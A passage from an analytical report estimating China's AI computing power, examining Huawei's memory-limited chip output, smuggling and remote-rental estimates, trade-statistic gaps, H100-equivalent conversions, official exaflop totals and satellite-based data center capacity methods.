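Some of the disagreement may be about which chips count as Chinese. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, and many of Huawei's chips contain foreign parts. Specialists who took apart a 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processor silicon from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Such a chip adds to China's stock but is poor evidence of what Chinese factories can make on their own. If Huawei produced only 200,000 chips in 2025, and all were 910Cs, the domestic term would fall from 904,000 H100e to about 520,000, below the bottom of ChinaTalk's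 interval.

### Why memory limits Huawei

An AI chip is a package of several pieces of silicon. The processor die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to it hold the model's weights and deliver them to the die. If the memory is too slow, the die sits idle until the data arrives. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory dies and wiring them together, a difficult process that Chinese companies are only beginning to carry out in volume.

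Analysts can use the capacity of China's chip plants to estimate how many processor dies the country could make. SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC, the most advanced Chinese manufacturer, would be able to process at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. A wafer is the silicon disc on which a plant prints its dies, and it holds about 80 dies the size of those in Huawei's 910C chip. Suppose Huawei gets 20,000 of these wafers a month. If 40 percent of the dies work, Huawei receives 640,000 good dies a month. Each 910C needs two, so Huawei could make 3.8 million chips a year, nearly five times what Epoch AI estimates it produced in 2025. Huawei also had nearly three million dies that TSMC had made for it illicitly in 2023 and 2024, according to McGuire.

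Memory is much scarcer. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of HBM before the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024, according to a September 2026 report by Epoch AI. This is enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips, which include the 910C, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It therefore estimates Huawei's output for that year by going through each source of memory in turn.

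| Source of memory | Huawei chip | Estimated number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory of a more common type, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Remaining Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 950DT | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 |

Only 16 percent of these chips would use Chinese HBM, and half would have no HBM. Huawei seems to have designed the 950PR around the shortage. The chip is meant for the stage of inference when a model reads the user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic but moves relatively little data. The 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100e, less than 4 percent of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in the same year.

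The figure for Chinese HBM comes from another chain of estimates, and none of the inputs is public. Epoch AI starts with the number of wafers that CXMT devotes to HBM, which SemiAnalysis expects to rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. It estimates how much usable HBM the wafers will yield, assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of it, and divides by the amount each chip needs. It also assumes that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip.

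The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026. Epoch AI treats this as support for its estimate, but the two figures are not fully independent, because the largest number in the table, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a press report of Huawei's own plans. If Huawei has exaggerated its plans, both totals are too high.

### Smuggled chips

The evidence on smuggling is different because everyone involved tries not to leave records. Zakaria began with an estimate for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. Its researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for chips that the United States does not allow China to buy. The sellers' stated stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable. Using press reports as well, CNAS estimated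 that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024.

For 2025, Zakaria ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each uncertain quantity from a range the analyst considers plausible, calculates the total, and repeats the process many times. Zakaria used 200,000 repetitions, and the median result was 312,000 H100e. The median had been 240,000 until American prosecutors announced a large case involving the server maker Supermicro. Zakaria then raised one of the inputs, which increased the estimate by 30 percent.

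Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the smuggled total through the end of 2025 higher, at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The group estimated this total in two ways. One estimate starts from known cases of diversion, because every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain. The other starts from the resale market in China, where nearly all smuggled chips have to be sold.

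The diversion cases come from indictments and investigative journalism, and together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of this:

- Supermicro. American prosecutors allege that several of its employees sold $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, which passed most of them on to China through brokers. Epoch AI counts this as about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The indictment specifically traces only $510 million worth to China.
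- Megaspeed. This Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia took stock of the company's data centers, it found about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would be about 111,000 H100e. Nobody has shown that they went to China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that traces illicit networks, found that the company's tangled ownership may lead back to China.

Epoch AI then counts only part of the alleged total. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers were diverted to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It takes off about another 20 percent to allow for errors in the reports. By a rough calculation, this leaves about 150,000 H100e.

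The next step is to divide the 150,000 H100e by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light. The report's main text puts this rate between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent, with a median of 24.5. The table shows the results for different rates.

| Assumed detection rate | Implied total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
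| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 188,000 |

The range from 10 to 80 percent alone changes the answer eightfold, nearly as much as the roughly ninefold spread in Epoch AI's simulation of diversion (180,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of about 530,000). The discrepancy between the text and the footnote affects only the low end of the range.

The assumed detection rate is based mainly on rates for other crimes. Investigators are thought to detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling, because catching one repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals. This is plausible, but chip smuggling may be much easier or harder to detect than tax evasion. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence doesn't show where in the range the true rate lies.

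The resale estimate doesn't use a detection rate, but it relies on other guesses. In the summer of 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 sellers of restricted chips in China, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have them. Following CNAS, Epoch AI assumes that 38 to 150 sellers operated in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. If 75 sellers sell 1,600 chips each, they sell 120,000 a year, and the total including private deals is about 146,000. Over both years, this method gives about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

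Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined interval is narrower than either of the original two. This is justified if the two methods' errors are independent, and they partly are, because prosecutors in the United States and sellers in China see different ends of the trade. But both methods rely on investigative journalists, and the two sets of evidence share five cases, so the combined interval is probably somewhat too narrow.

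The gap between Epoch AI's total and ChinaTalk's comes more from the kinds of chips than from their number. Epoch AI estimates 466,000 smuggled chips, 23 percent more than the 378,000 it derives from the work of CNAS and ChinaTalk, but its total in H100 equivalents (H100e) is 47 percent higher. It assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, such as the B200, each worth about 2.5 H100e. Zakaria's figure for 2024 is slightly too high, which narrows the gap. He counted each of the 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate as a full H100e, although CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s. Epoch AI converts the same estimate to 103,000 H100e.

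Documents can prove that smuggling happens, but they reveal very little of it. In September 2026, C4ADS reported 50 shipments of restricted chips that reached China or Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million in total, about half a percent of the sum in the Supermicro case. Chinese procurement records showed universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips in six months. These numbers provide a reliable minimum, but it is so low that it barely narrows the estimate.

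### Mirror trade statistics

Analysts can look for smuggling in customs data without waiting for a prosecution. When a server goes from Malaysia to China, Malaysia should record an export and China should record an import. Analysts call these paired records mirror statistics. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion worth leaving for China, a difference of $3.2 billion.

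A smuggler has good reason to lie to Malaysian customs, because an accurate declaration could reveal a violation of American export controls. The Chinese buyer has much less reason to lie, since selling these chips is legal in China. A false declaration can keep a shipment out of Malaysia's server export figures. In June 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 72 servers with AI chips worth about $13 million that had been declared as ordinary computer components, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026).

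At around $35,000 per chip, a typical price for H100s in complete servers, $3.2 billion would buy about 91,000 H100e. If the servers contained B200s at about $45,000 per chip, the same sum would buy about 178,000 H100e. Both amounts would be well within Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, which covers all routes.

Mirror statistics can also disagree for reasons other than smuggling. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore can therefore appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Singapore. Importers usually include freight and insurance in the value, and some countries leave goods that only pass through a free trade zone out of their export figures. Freight and insurance can't explain a sixfold difference, but the other recording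 differences might explain a good part of it. Also, not every server contains AI chips. Large-scale smuggling would produce a gap like this, but an analyst would need to know how large such gaps are for other electronics before treating it as strong evidence.

Trade figures from further up the supply chain are more ambiguous. In March 2025, Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computers to Malaysia, more than four times as much as a year earlier and about 550 times as much as in March 2023, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. But Malaysia was also building data centers, and buyers everywhere were hurrying to get chips before a new American export rule took effect. Exports would have risen steeply even if every server had stayed in Malaysia, so the increase is only weak evidence that servers were sent on to other countries, with a likelihood ratio not far above 1.

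### Three shares of the world's compute

Public estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5 percent to about an eighth. The estimates differ mostly because they include different things.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), published in April, gives the lowest estimate of China's share of the world's AI compute. It found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, counting Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China but not smuggled chips or remote compute. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where chips had gone since 2022, and put about 10 percent in China and 72 percent in the United States. The Chinese figure includes all the chips China makes for itself. It may also include some smuggled servers, because customs records cover imported hardware whether or not American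 law permits the sale. The highest estimate is ChinaTalk's, which divides its count of 2.8 million H100 equivalents in China by a world total of 20 million. The result is 14 percent, or about a seventh, though ChinaTalk calls it about an eighth.

ChinaTalk's own numbers reproduce most of the spread if one adds its terms one at a time.

| China's compute includes | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
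| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| Also other Chinese designers' chips | 1.37 million | 6.8% |
| Also smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9.1% |
| Also remote compute | 2.85 million | 14.2% |

With Epoch AI's higher figure for smuggling, the third row would be 10.1 percent. So the published shares hardly contradict each other, and the right one to use depends on the question. The share inside the country, about 9 or 10 percent, shows what China would have if other countries cut off its access to their data centers. The share that includes remote compute is better for judging what Chinese laboratories can use today. The 5 percent figure describes legal ownership, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) cautions that ownership is not the same as use. The shares also depend on the date, and the October estimate covers some months of 2026, when American companies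 were adding chips quickly.

Some lower counts include only computer systems confirmed to exist. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) used such data to compare countries and told readers to treat the Chinese figures as a minimum, because coverage was limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

### What a government could hide or inflate

The figure for legal imports comes from the accounts of the American companies Nvidia and AMD, so the Chinese government can do little to falsify it. Nvidia would have to deceive its own investors and auditors. If Nvidia's withdrawal from the Chinese market lasts, this best-documented part of the stock will stop growing, and new chips will come mostly from Huawei and from smugglers. The estimates would then become less certain each year, even if analysts' methods got no worse.

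Huawei could easily exaggerate its output in announcements and leaks to the press, but the supply of memory limits how many chips it could plausibly claim. Making five million Ascends with HBM in 2026, for example, would require far more memory than CXMT and the known stockpile could provide. Huawei could hide production more easily, because it doesn't have to publish its sales. If it secretly held more foreign memory than analysts think, it could also make more chips than their models allow. Listed companies such as Cambricon have less freedom to overstate or understate their output, because false accounts would mislead their own shareholders.

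Those who estimate Huawei's output may have a stake in the answer, as American advocates of air power did during the bomber gap. A low figure suggests that export controls are working, and the lowest estimate for 2025 came from the Commerce Department, which administers the controls. A high figure suggests that the controls only reduce Nvidia's sales, which is an argument for loosening them. These interests are a reason to prefer estimates whose inputs other people can check, though they don't show that any of the numbers are wrong.

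Smugglers already hide their shipments, so Beijing would have to do very little to conceal them. Exaggeration is more likely to come from sellers, who may advertise stock they don't have or list the same servers in several places. Beijing also controls some of the customs data. It could easily stop publishing China's server imports by country, or record them in a broader category, and analysts would no longer be able to see the Malaysian gap. An analyst who noticed the change would have to draw conclusions from the missing data, much as Flyorov did when the fission papers stopped.

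## From chips owned to computing power used

A count of the chips inside China doesn't show how much computing Chinese companies do. They rent many chips abroad, some of their chips at home sit idle, and two chips with the same H100e rating can do very different amounts of useful work.

### Chips rented abroad

ChinaTalk put remote compute at about 1 million H100e, the largest term in the count. Zakaria started from a list of known projects and gave each a range of possible sizes. The biggest uncertainty was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle. He added ranges for Tencent and Alibaba projects in Southeast Asia, and used tender documents and press reports to estimate ranges for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. He then multiplied the sum by a factor for undiscovered rentals. This factor is mostly a guess, like the detection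 rate in the smuggling estimates.

Zakaria calls the remote term the most uncertain, but his interval for it (600,000 to 1.8 million) spans a factor of three, while his interval for smuggled chips spans a factor of seven. The remote interval is therefore probably too narrow.

Some contracts are public. Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Each B200 counts as 2.5 H100 equivalents, so the contract covers 37,500 H100 equivalents. It would take 27 contracts of this size to reach ChinaTalk's total.

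Cloud providers know who their customers are, but they don't publish what share of their computing serves Chinese companies. Zakaria asked the four largest American providers for this figure, and none would tell him. He found the least information about the smaller specialized providers known as neoclouds. The US government may not know much more. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in August 2026.

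Without data from the providers, the possible range is very wide. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, started with the roughly 20 million H100e of advanced chips sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services left 16 million. Removing the chips that American frontier laboratories use left 11 million, and sorting out the smaller buyers left about 9 million. Chinese companies would reach this ceiling only if they rented every chip on the market. For a lower limit, King added up the rentals journalists had reported and got 670,000. She thinks the true figure is probably close to that. ChinaTalk's estimate is similar, but both rely on press reports about the same kinds of projects, especially in Malaysia, so they could have missed the same rentals.

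Chips abroad may also be more useful to Chinese companies than ChinaTalk supposed. Alibaba and ByteDance have used chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Zakaria doubted that chips abroad could support large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. The delay does not seem to prevent such training, because most of the data moves between chips in the same data center, and engineers in China only need to send instructions and collect results. A reader of the article made a similar objection and suggested that Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

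Renting these chips was legal until November 2026, when the US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), requires a license to supply advanced chips to overseas data centers that provide "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in China. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the department's measure of chip speed, and that existing data centers have 90 days to get a license. *Silent Saboteurs* (Rhodium Group, 2025) equates 790 million of these units with about 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Splitting a million H100e among data centers below the threshold would take more than 1,300 sites.

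The license applications could therefore give Washington its first good count of remote compute, though the rule is also likely to reduce the amount. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says some data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly already trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Others may hide their tenants behind companies registered elsewhere. The rule covers only overseas data centers, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment had warned that restricting only foreign rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent there.

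### The Thailand allegation

On July 22, 2026, six days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, White House science director Michael Kratsios accused the company of using restricted chips. He wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", Chiacu reported for Reuters. Moonshot did not immediately reply. China's commerce ministry later rejected a related charge that Chinese companies had distilled American models, according to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

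In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), McGuire writes that the White House said Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand. The accusation quoted by Reuters is more cautious. It describes training as the likely use of the chips and refers to Moonshot's models in general. An analyst should record the claim as the judgment of an official who may have had secret evidence, but who also had a political reason to attribute a Chinese success to American technology.

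Whether Moonshot bought or rented the servers also matters, because renting them in Thailand would have been legal in July, while buying them through an intermediary could have violated export controls. The Commerce Department opened a formal investigation into whether companies like Moonshot were getting advanced American chips, according to Schwartz.

*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing documents, seen by Bloomberg, for the $64.8 million rental of 32 servers in the western city of Qingyang. The servers' owner, a Beijing company that presents itself as a drone distributor, had bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputed the documents and said it had no business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

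If each server holds eight chips, as is common, the deal covers 256 chips, or about 640 H100e, which hardly changes any national total. The price is more informative. Bloomberg estimated that it was about 350 percent above the going rate in the United States, and companies wouldn't pay that much if chips of this quality were plentiful in China.

### Working back from demand

In ChinaTalk's companion article, Nick Corvino adds up the computing power China needs to serve users and train models, then allows for idle chips.

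| Step | Calculation | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Chips busy serving users at an average moment | Sum of all uses | 237,000 |
| Chips installed for serving | 237,000 ÷ 55% | 431,000 |
| Chips installed for training | 298 million chip-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours per chip | 128,000 |
| Smallest fleet that could do the work | 431,000 + 128,000 | 558,000 |
| Whole fleet | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

The largest part of the first row is 50,000 H100e for businesses that build AI into their own software. Corvino had little Chinese data on this, so he started with OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organizations each used more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. If one H100e produces 0.8 million tokens an hour, these customers need at least 41,000 H100e running continuously. Corvino then added a rough allowance for other American companies and assumed that Chinese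 businesses use 40 percent as much as American ones. He has the least confidence in another entry, 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses, because there is almost no public information about military AI.

One of the smaller entries looks wrong. Corvino says 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need only about 1,000 H100e. At the rate he uses for businesses, they would need about 15,600. Much smaller models might serve these users, but if not, the first row is about 6 percent too low.

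For training, Corvino started with the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. He raised this by half because he believes Chinese laboratories understate how much computing they use, to appear efficient and to avoid attention from export control officials. His national total equals about 71 runs of this adjusted size per year. He assumed training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent utilization, which gives the 2,336 hours in the table.

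The last step has by far the largest effect, multiplying the answer by five. Corvino based the 20 percent on conversations and a range others had proposed, not on measurements. He says each percentage point changes the result by about 186,000 H100e, but that is the average over his range of 10 to 30 percent. Going from 10 to 11 percent removes about 507,000 H100e, while going from 29 to 30 removes about 64,000.

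The calculation also seems to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20 percent as the share of all China's chips "doing anything at a given moment". But he had already allowed for idle chips when he divided by 55 percent, and again when he assumed that training clusters run for only four months a year. To count idle time once, an analyst would divide the number of busy chips by 20 percent. Training takes 298 million chip-hours a year, which equals an average of 34,000 busy chips. Adding the 237,000 chips busy serving users gives a total of 271,000 busy chips.

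| Share of the fleet in use | ChinaTalk's calculation (558,000 ÷ share) | Counting idle time once (271,000 ÷ share) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

With this correction, the central estimate falls to half of ChinaTalk's supply-side figure, and the two match only if about 10 percent of China's chips are in use.

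Corvino and Zakaria worked separately and compared results only after finishing, so neither adjusted his number to fit the other's. But the demand-side range of 1.9 to 5.6 million covers nearly all of the supply-side interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million, so the two estimates would have been compatible almost whatever the true figure was. The demand-side method is better at setting a minimum. If the estimates of China's workloads are about right, the country can't be using fewer than 271,000 H100e, and in practice it needs considerably more to handle busy hours.

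### Idle chips and empty buildings

Public evidence on how many Chinese chips sit idle is thin. The best figure comes from researchers who studied Alibaba Cloud's marketplace, where customers can choose among many models. They found that 17.7 percent of the chips were serving only 1.35 percent of requests, according to a passage quoted in a discussion of *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*. Most customers wanted a few popular models, so the chips reserved for the others got little use. The case shows how a well-run company can end up with idle chips, but it covers only one marketplace. Alibaba then developed a system to share chips among models, so some of this waste was temporary.

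Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that China has fully powered but empty data centers, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Huang was making a case for selling chips to China, and used the claim to argue that export controls would not hold the country back. If he is right, the empty buildings show that China has spare power and space but lacks chips, whereas buildings full of unused chips would suggest that it lacks customers, good software or skilled operators.

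A rival's idle chips still matter because its government could order companies to hand over spare capacity in a crisis, or a laboratory could rent it for a large training run. If 20 percent of a fleet is busy on an average day, that figure is a fair measure of its current work but understates what it could do next month. However, many of the idle chips might not be usable for these purposes because they are scattered among small sites, still in transit or waiting for repairs.

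A country could easily hide its utilization. Outsiders can't see what a chip is calculating, and an operator could keep chips busy with pointless work.

### How H100e misjudges some chips

H100e leaves out memory speed, which often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model answers a user, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory.

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each. To produce one token, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes, which takes an H100 about 21 milliseconds at about 3.3 terabytes a second. The arithmetic for the token takes about 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed, so with a single user the chip would spend nearly all its time waiting for data. Operators reduce this waste by answering many users at once, since one reading of the weights can serve them all. But the chip must also read each user's conversation history from memory,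 so memory often remains the limit.

Whether chips are used to train models or to serve users matters most for the H20, which has slow arithmetic but fast memory. ChinaTalk counts China's 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100e. If each one serves users as well as an H100 does, they count as 1.5 million H100e for that purpose, and the stock inside China rises from 1.8 million to about 3.1 million. An analyst estimating how many copies of a model China can run should therefore give the H20s much more weight than one estimating how large a model it can train.

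Huawei's chips tend to perform below their H100e rating in practice. ChinaTalk counts each 910C as about 0.77 H100e, based on its peak speed, but *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that the chip reached about 60 percent of an H100's performance in DeepSeek's tests. It also reports that developers find Huawei's software unstable and badly documented, with frequent crashes. Huawei has sent engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their programs from Nvidia's software.

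These problems do the most harm in training, when thousands of chips have to exchange results continuously and one failure can hold up the rest. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does the training work of eight to ten 910Cs, though its peak speed is only about 3.3 times as high. If an H100 delivers the same share of its peak speed as a GB300, a 910C equals about 0.26 to 0.32 H100e for training. The 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count would then equal about 170,000 to 210,000 H100e instead of 499,000. These ratios come from Cunningham's model of the hardware, not from side-by-side tests.

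Chinese chips can nevertheless train large models. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said in 2026 that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham checked whether this was plausible. LongCat has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so for 35 trillion tokens the total is

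6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which suggests they were Huawei's older 910B or something similar. If 50,000 of these ran at 30 percent of their peak speed, they would finish the run in about 20 days without interruptions. Cunningham estimates 33 days, allowing for failures and restarts. The claim is therefore credible, although Meituan hasn't said how long the run took or how often chips failed.

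Adding up H100e also hides that chips from different companies don't work together easily. Cambricon's, Huawei's and Nvidia's chips use different software and connections, and Cunningham found little public evidence that anyone has trained one model across several makes of chip. A country with 100,000 H100e from each of five manufacturers can serve many users, but it probably can't use all 500,000 for a single training run.

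### The DeepSeek transcript

In July 2026, a transcript of a private meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors appeared online. It quotes him as saying that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent B-series chips.

Nobody has publicly authenticated the transcript. According to Cunningham, Bloomberg reported on July 25 that DeepSeek had paused a planned funding round and that Liang was frustrated that confidential discussions had become public. This suggests a real leak, but the copies in circulation could still contain mistakes or additions. Liang also had reason to reassure his audience, since investors want to hear that a company has enough chips. He had less reason to mislead Washington in a meeting he expected to stay private.

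The numbers are at least consistent with what outsiders know about the chips. If DeepSeek's chips were 910Cs, 16,000 of them would equal about 12,300 H100e, while 4,000 of Nvidia's B200s would equal 10,000 H100e. Cunningham finds a ratio of four to one reasonable for serving users, where he estimates that it takes three to five Huawei chips to match one Nvidia chip. For training, he estimates that it takes eight to ten, which would make the same 16,000 chips equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 Nvidia chips.

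The allocation does not show which chips DeepSeek used to train its latest model, V4. Reuters reported that DeepSeek did some of the training on Huawei chips, but this could refer to the later stages, which need less computing power. Chiacu reports that a senior American official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip.

### Official totals in exaflops

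Chinese officials state the country's AI compute in exaflops. One exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. The official speech gave a figure of 1.59 million petaflops, or 1,590 exaflops, for the end of 2025, and the South China Morning Post reported a total of 1,882 exaflops in April 2026.

Converting either total into H100e depends on whether one uses chip speeds for ordinary or "sparse" calculations, as well as for 16-bit or 8-bit operations. In sparse calculations, the chip skips some of the operations, and the speeds Nvidia advertises for them are about twice as high as the ordinary ones.

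| What the total counts | Speed of one H100 (trillion operations per second) | 1,590 exaflops | 1,882 exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations | 989 | 1.6 million H100e | 1.9 million H100e |
| 8-bit operations, or sparse 16-bit | 1,978 | 0.8 million | 0.95 million |
| Sparse 8-bit operations | 3,956 | 0.4 million | 0.5 million |

The first row is closest to outside estimates of the stock inside China. ChinaTalk's figure is 1.8 million. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e, which it describes as roughly a third of the country's compute, implies a total of about 2 million. This makes 16-bit operations the most likely unit. But an analyst who chooses the unit because it fits the outside estimates can't then use the official total to confirm them.

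It is just as unclear what the total covers. It may leave out smuggled chips, which their owners have reason to hide, and it may include small chips that outside analysts exclude. Officials might also count data centers still under construction. ChinaTalk's figure for the stock inside China, without smuggled chips, is about 1.4 million H100e, so 1.6 million could be slightly too low or slightly too high depending on what it covers.

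A total compiled from many reports can also count the same chips more than once. The servers in Qingyang, for example, have an owner and a tenant and sit in one of China's national computing hubs. If all three reported the servers' 256 chips, the total would include 768 unless someone removed the duplicates. Local officials who want to show progress would have little reason to look for duplicates.

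A government can easily announce any number of exaflops, so the total is a signal in Jervis's sense. The trend may be more useful than the level. If both totals use the same definitions, China's compute grew by 18 percent between them, whatever kind of operation they count. But a change in what officials include could produce the same increase.

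## Data centers seen from outside

Estimates of how many chips China has depend mostly on company accounts, press reports and guesses about smuggling. Data centers provide physical evidence, because a large one is visible from space and its power supply and cooling limit how many chips it can run.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group estimates a data center's capacity, starting with how it finds the site. A news story, company announcement or planning document usually gives a rough location, and an analyst then searches satellite images of the area. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, analysts found a large patch of cleared land there and recognized the buildings on it as Amazon's because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

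Warehouses and factories can look like data centers from above, so analysts check for a combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. In China the substation often has a roof over it, so only the cables are visible.

The next step is to estimate IT power, the electricity that the site can supply to its computers. Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much the computers can use. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to work out how much heat a unit of a given type and size can remove. Then

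IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead is a number between 1 and about 1.4 that allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Finally, analysts convert power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the other computer equipment.

A building with an overhead of 1.1 and 50 chillers that can each remove 2 megawatts (MW) of heat can supply about 91 MW to its computers. An H100 and its share of the other equipment need about 1.5 kilowatts (kW), so the building could run about 61,000 H100s. The chips in Nvidia's newer GB200 servers need about 2.1 kW each but count as 2.5 H100e, so the building could instead run about 109,000 H100e of those chips.

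Analysts rarely know which chips a data center contains. Epoch AI usually infers this from its estimates of the owner's recent chip purchases, assuming installation takes about three months. A national total summed from data centers is therefore not a fully independent check on the chip counts.

### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI's cooling model produced estimates that were 77 to 118 percent of the other figures available for comparison. This range overstates the model's accuracy because the group had adjusted the model to fit those same figures. A fairer guide is Epoch AI's estimate that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site listed at 170 MW, the range would be about 121 to 238 MW. The equipment specifications allow for errors of up to a factor of two.

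One of the best checks on the model comes from a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. The model predicted 210.5 MW of cooling from the building's seven cooling towers, which have two large fans each. A permit gave the towers' water flow, which converts to almost exactly the same number. But a correct figure for cooling can still give the wrong IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists each building there at only 79 MW of IT power, while the formula with a typical overhead for Google would give at least 175 MW, so someone who had only the satellite image could easily have estimated double the listed power. Both figures can be right only if much of the cooling is spare or runs well below its rated capacity.

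Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled units at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings can lead to underestimates because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Analysts get better results by combining sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI used six, including satellite images and direct reports of the power supply. These gave estimates of 139 to 190 MW per building, including both computers and cooling, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. American data centers also need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often list the number of generators and the power of each. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*,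 a study by the Federation of American Scientists, gives a range of 200 to 500 MW for estimates based on cooling at xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, where the published figure was 300 MW.

### Why megawatts mislead

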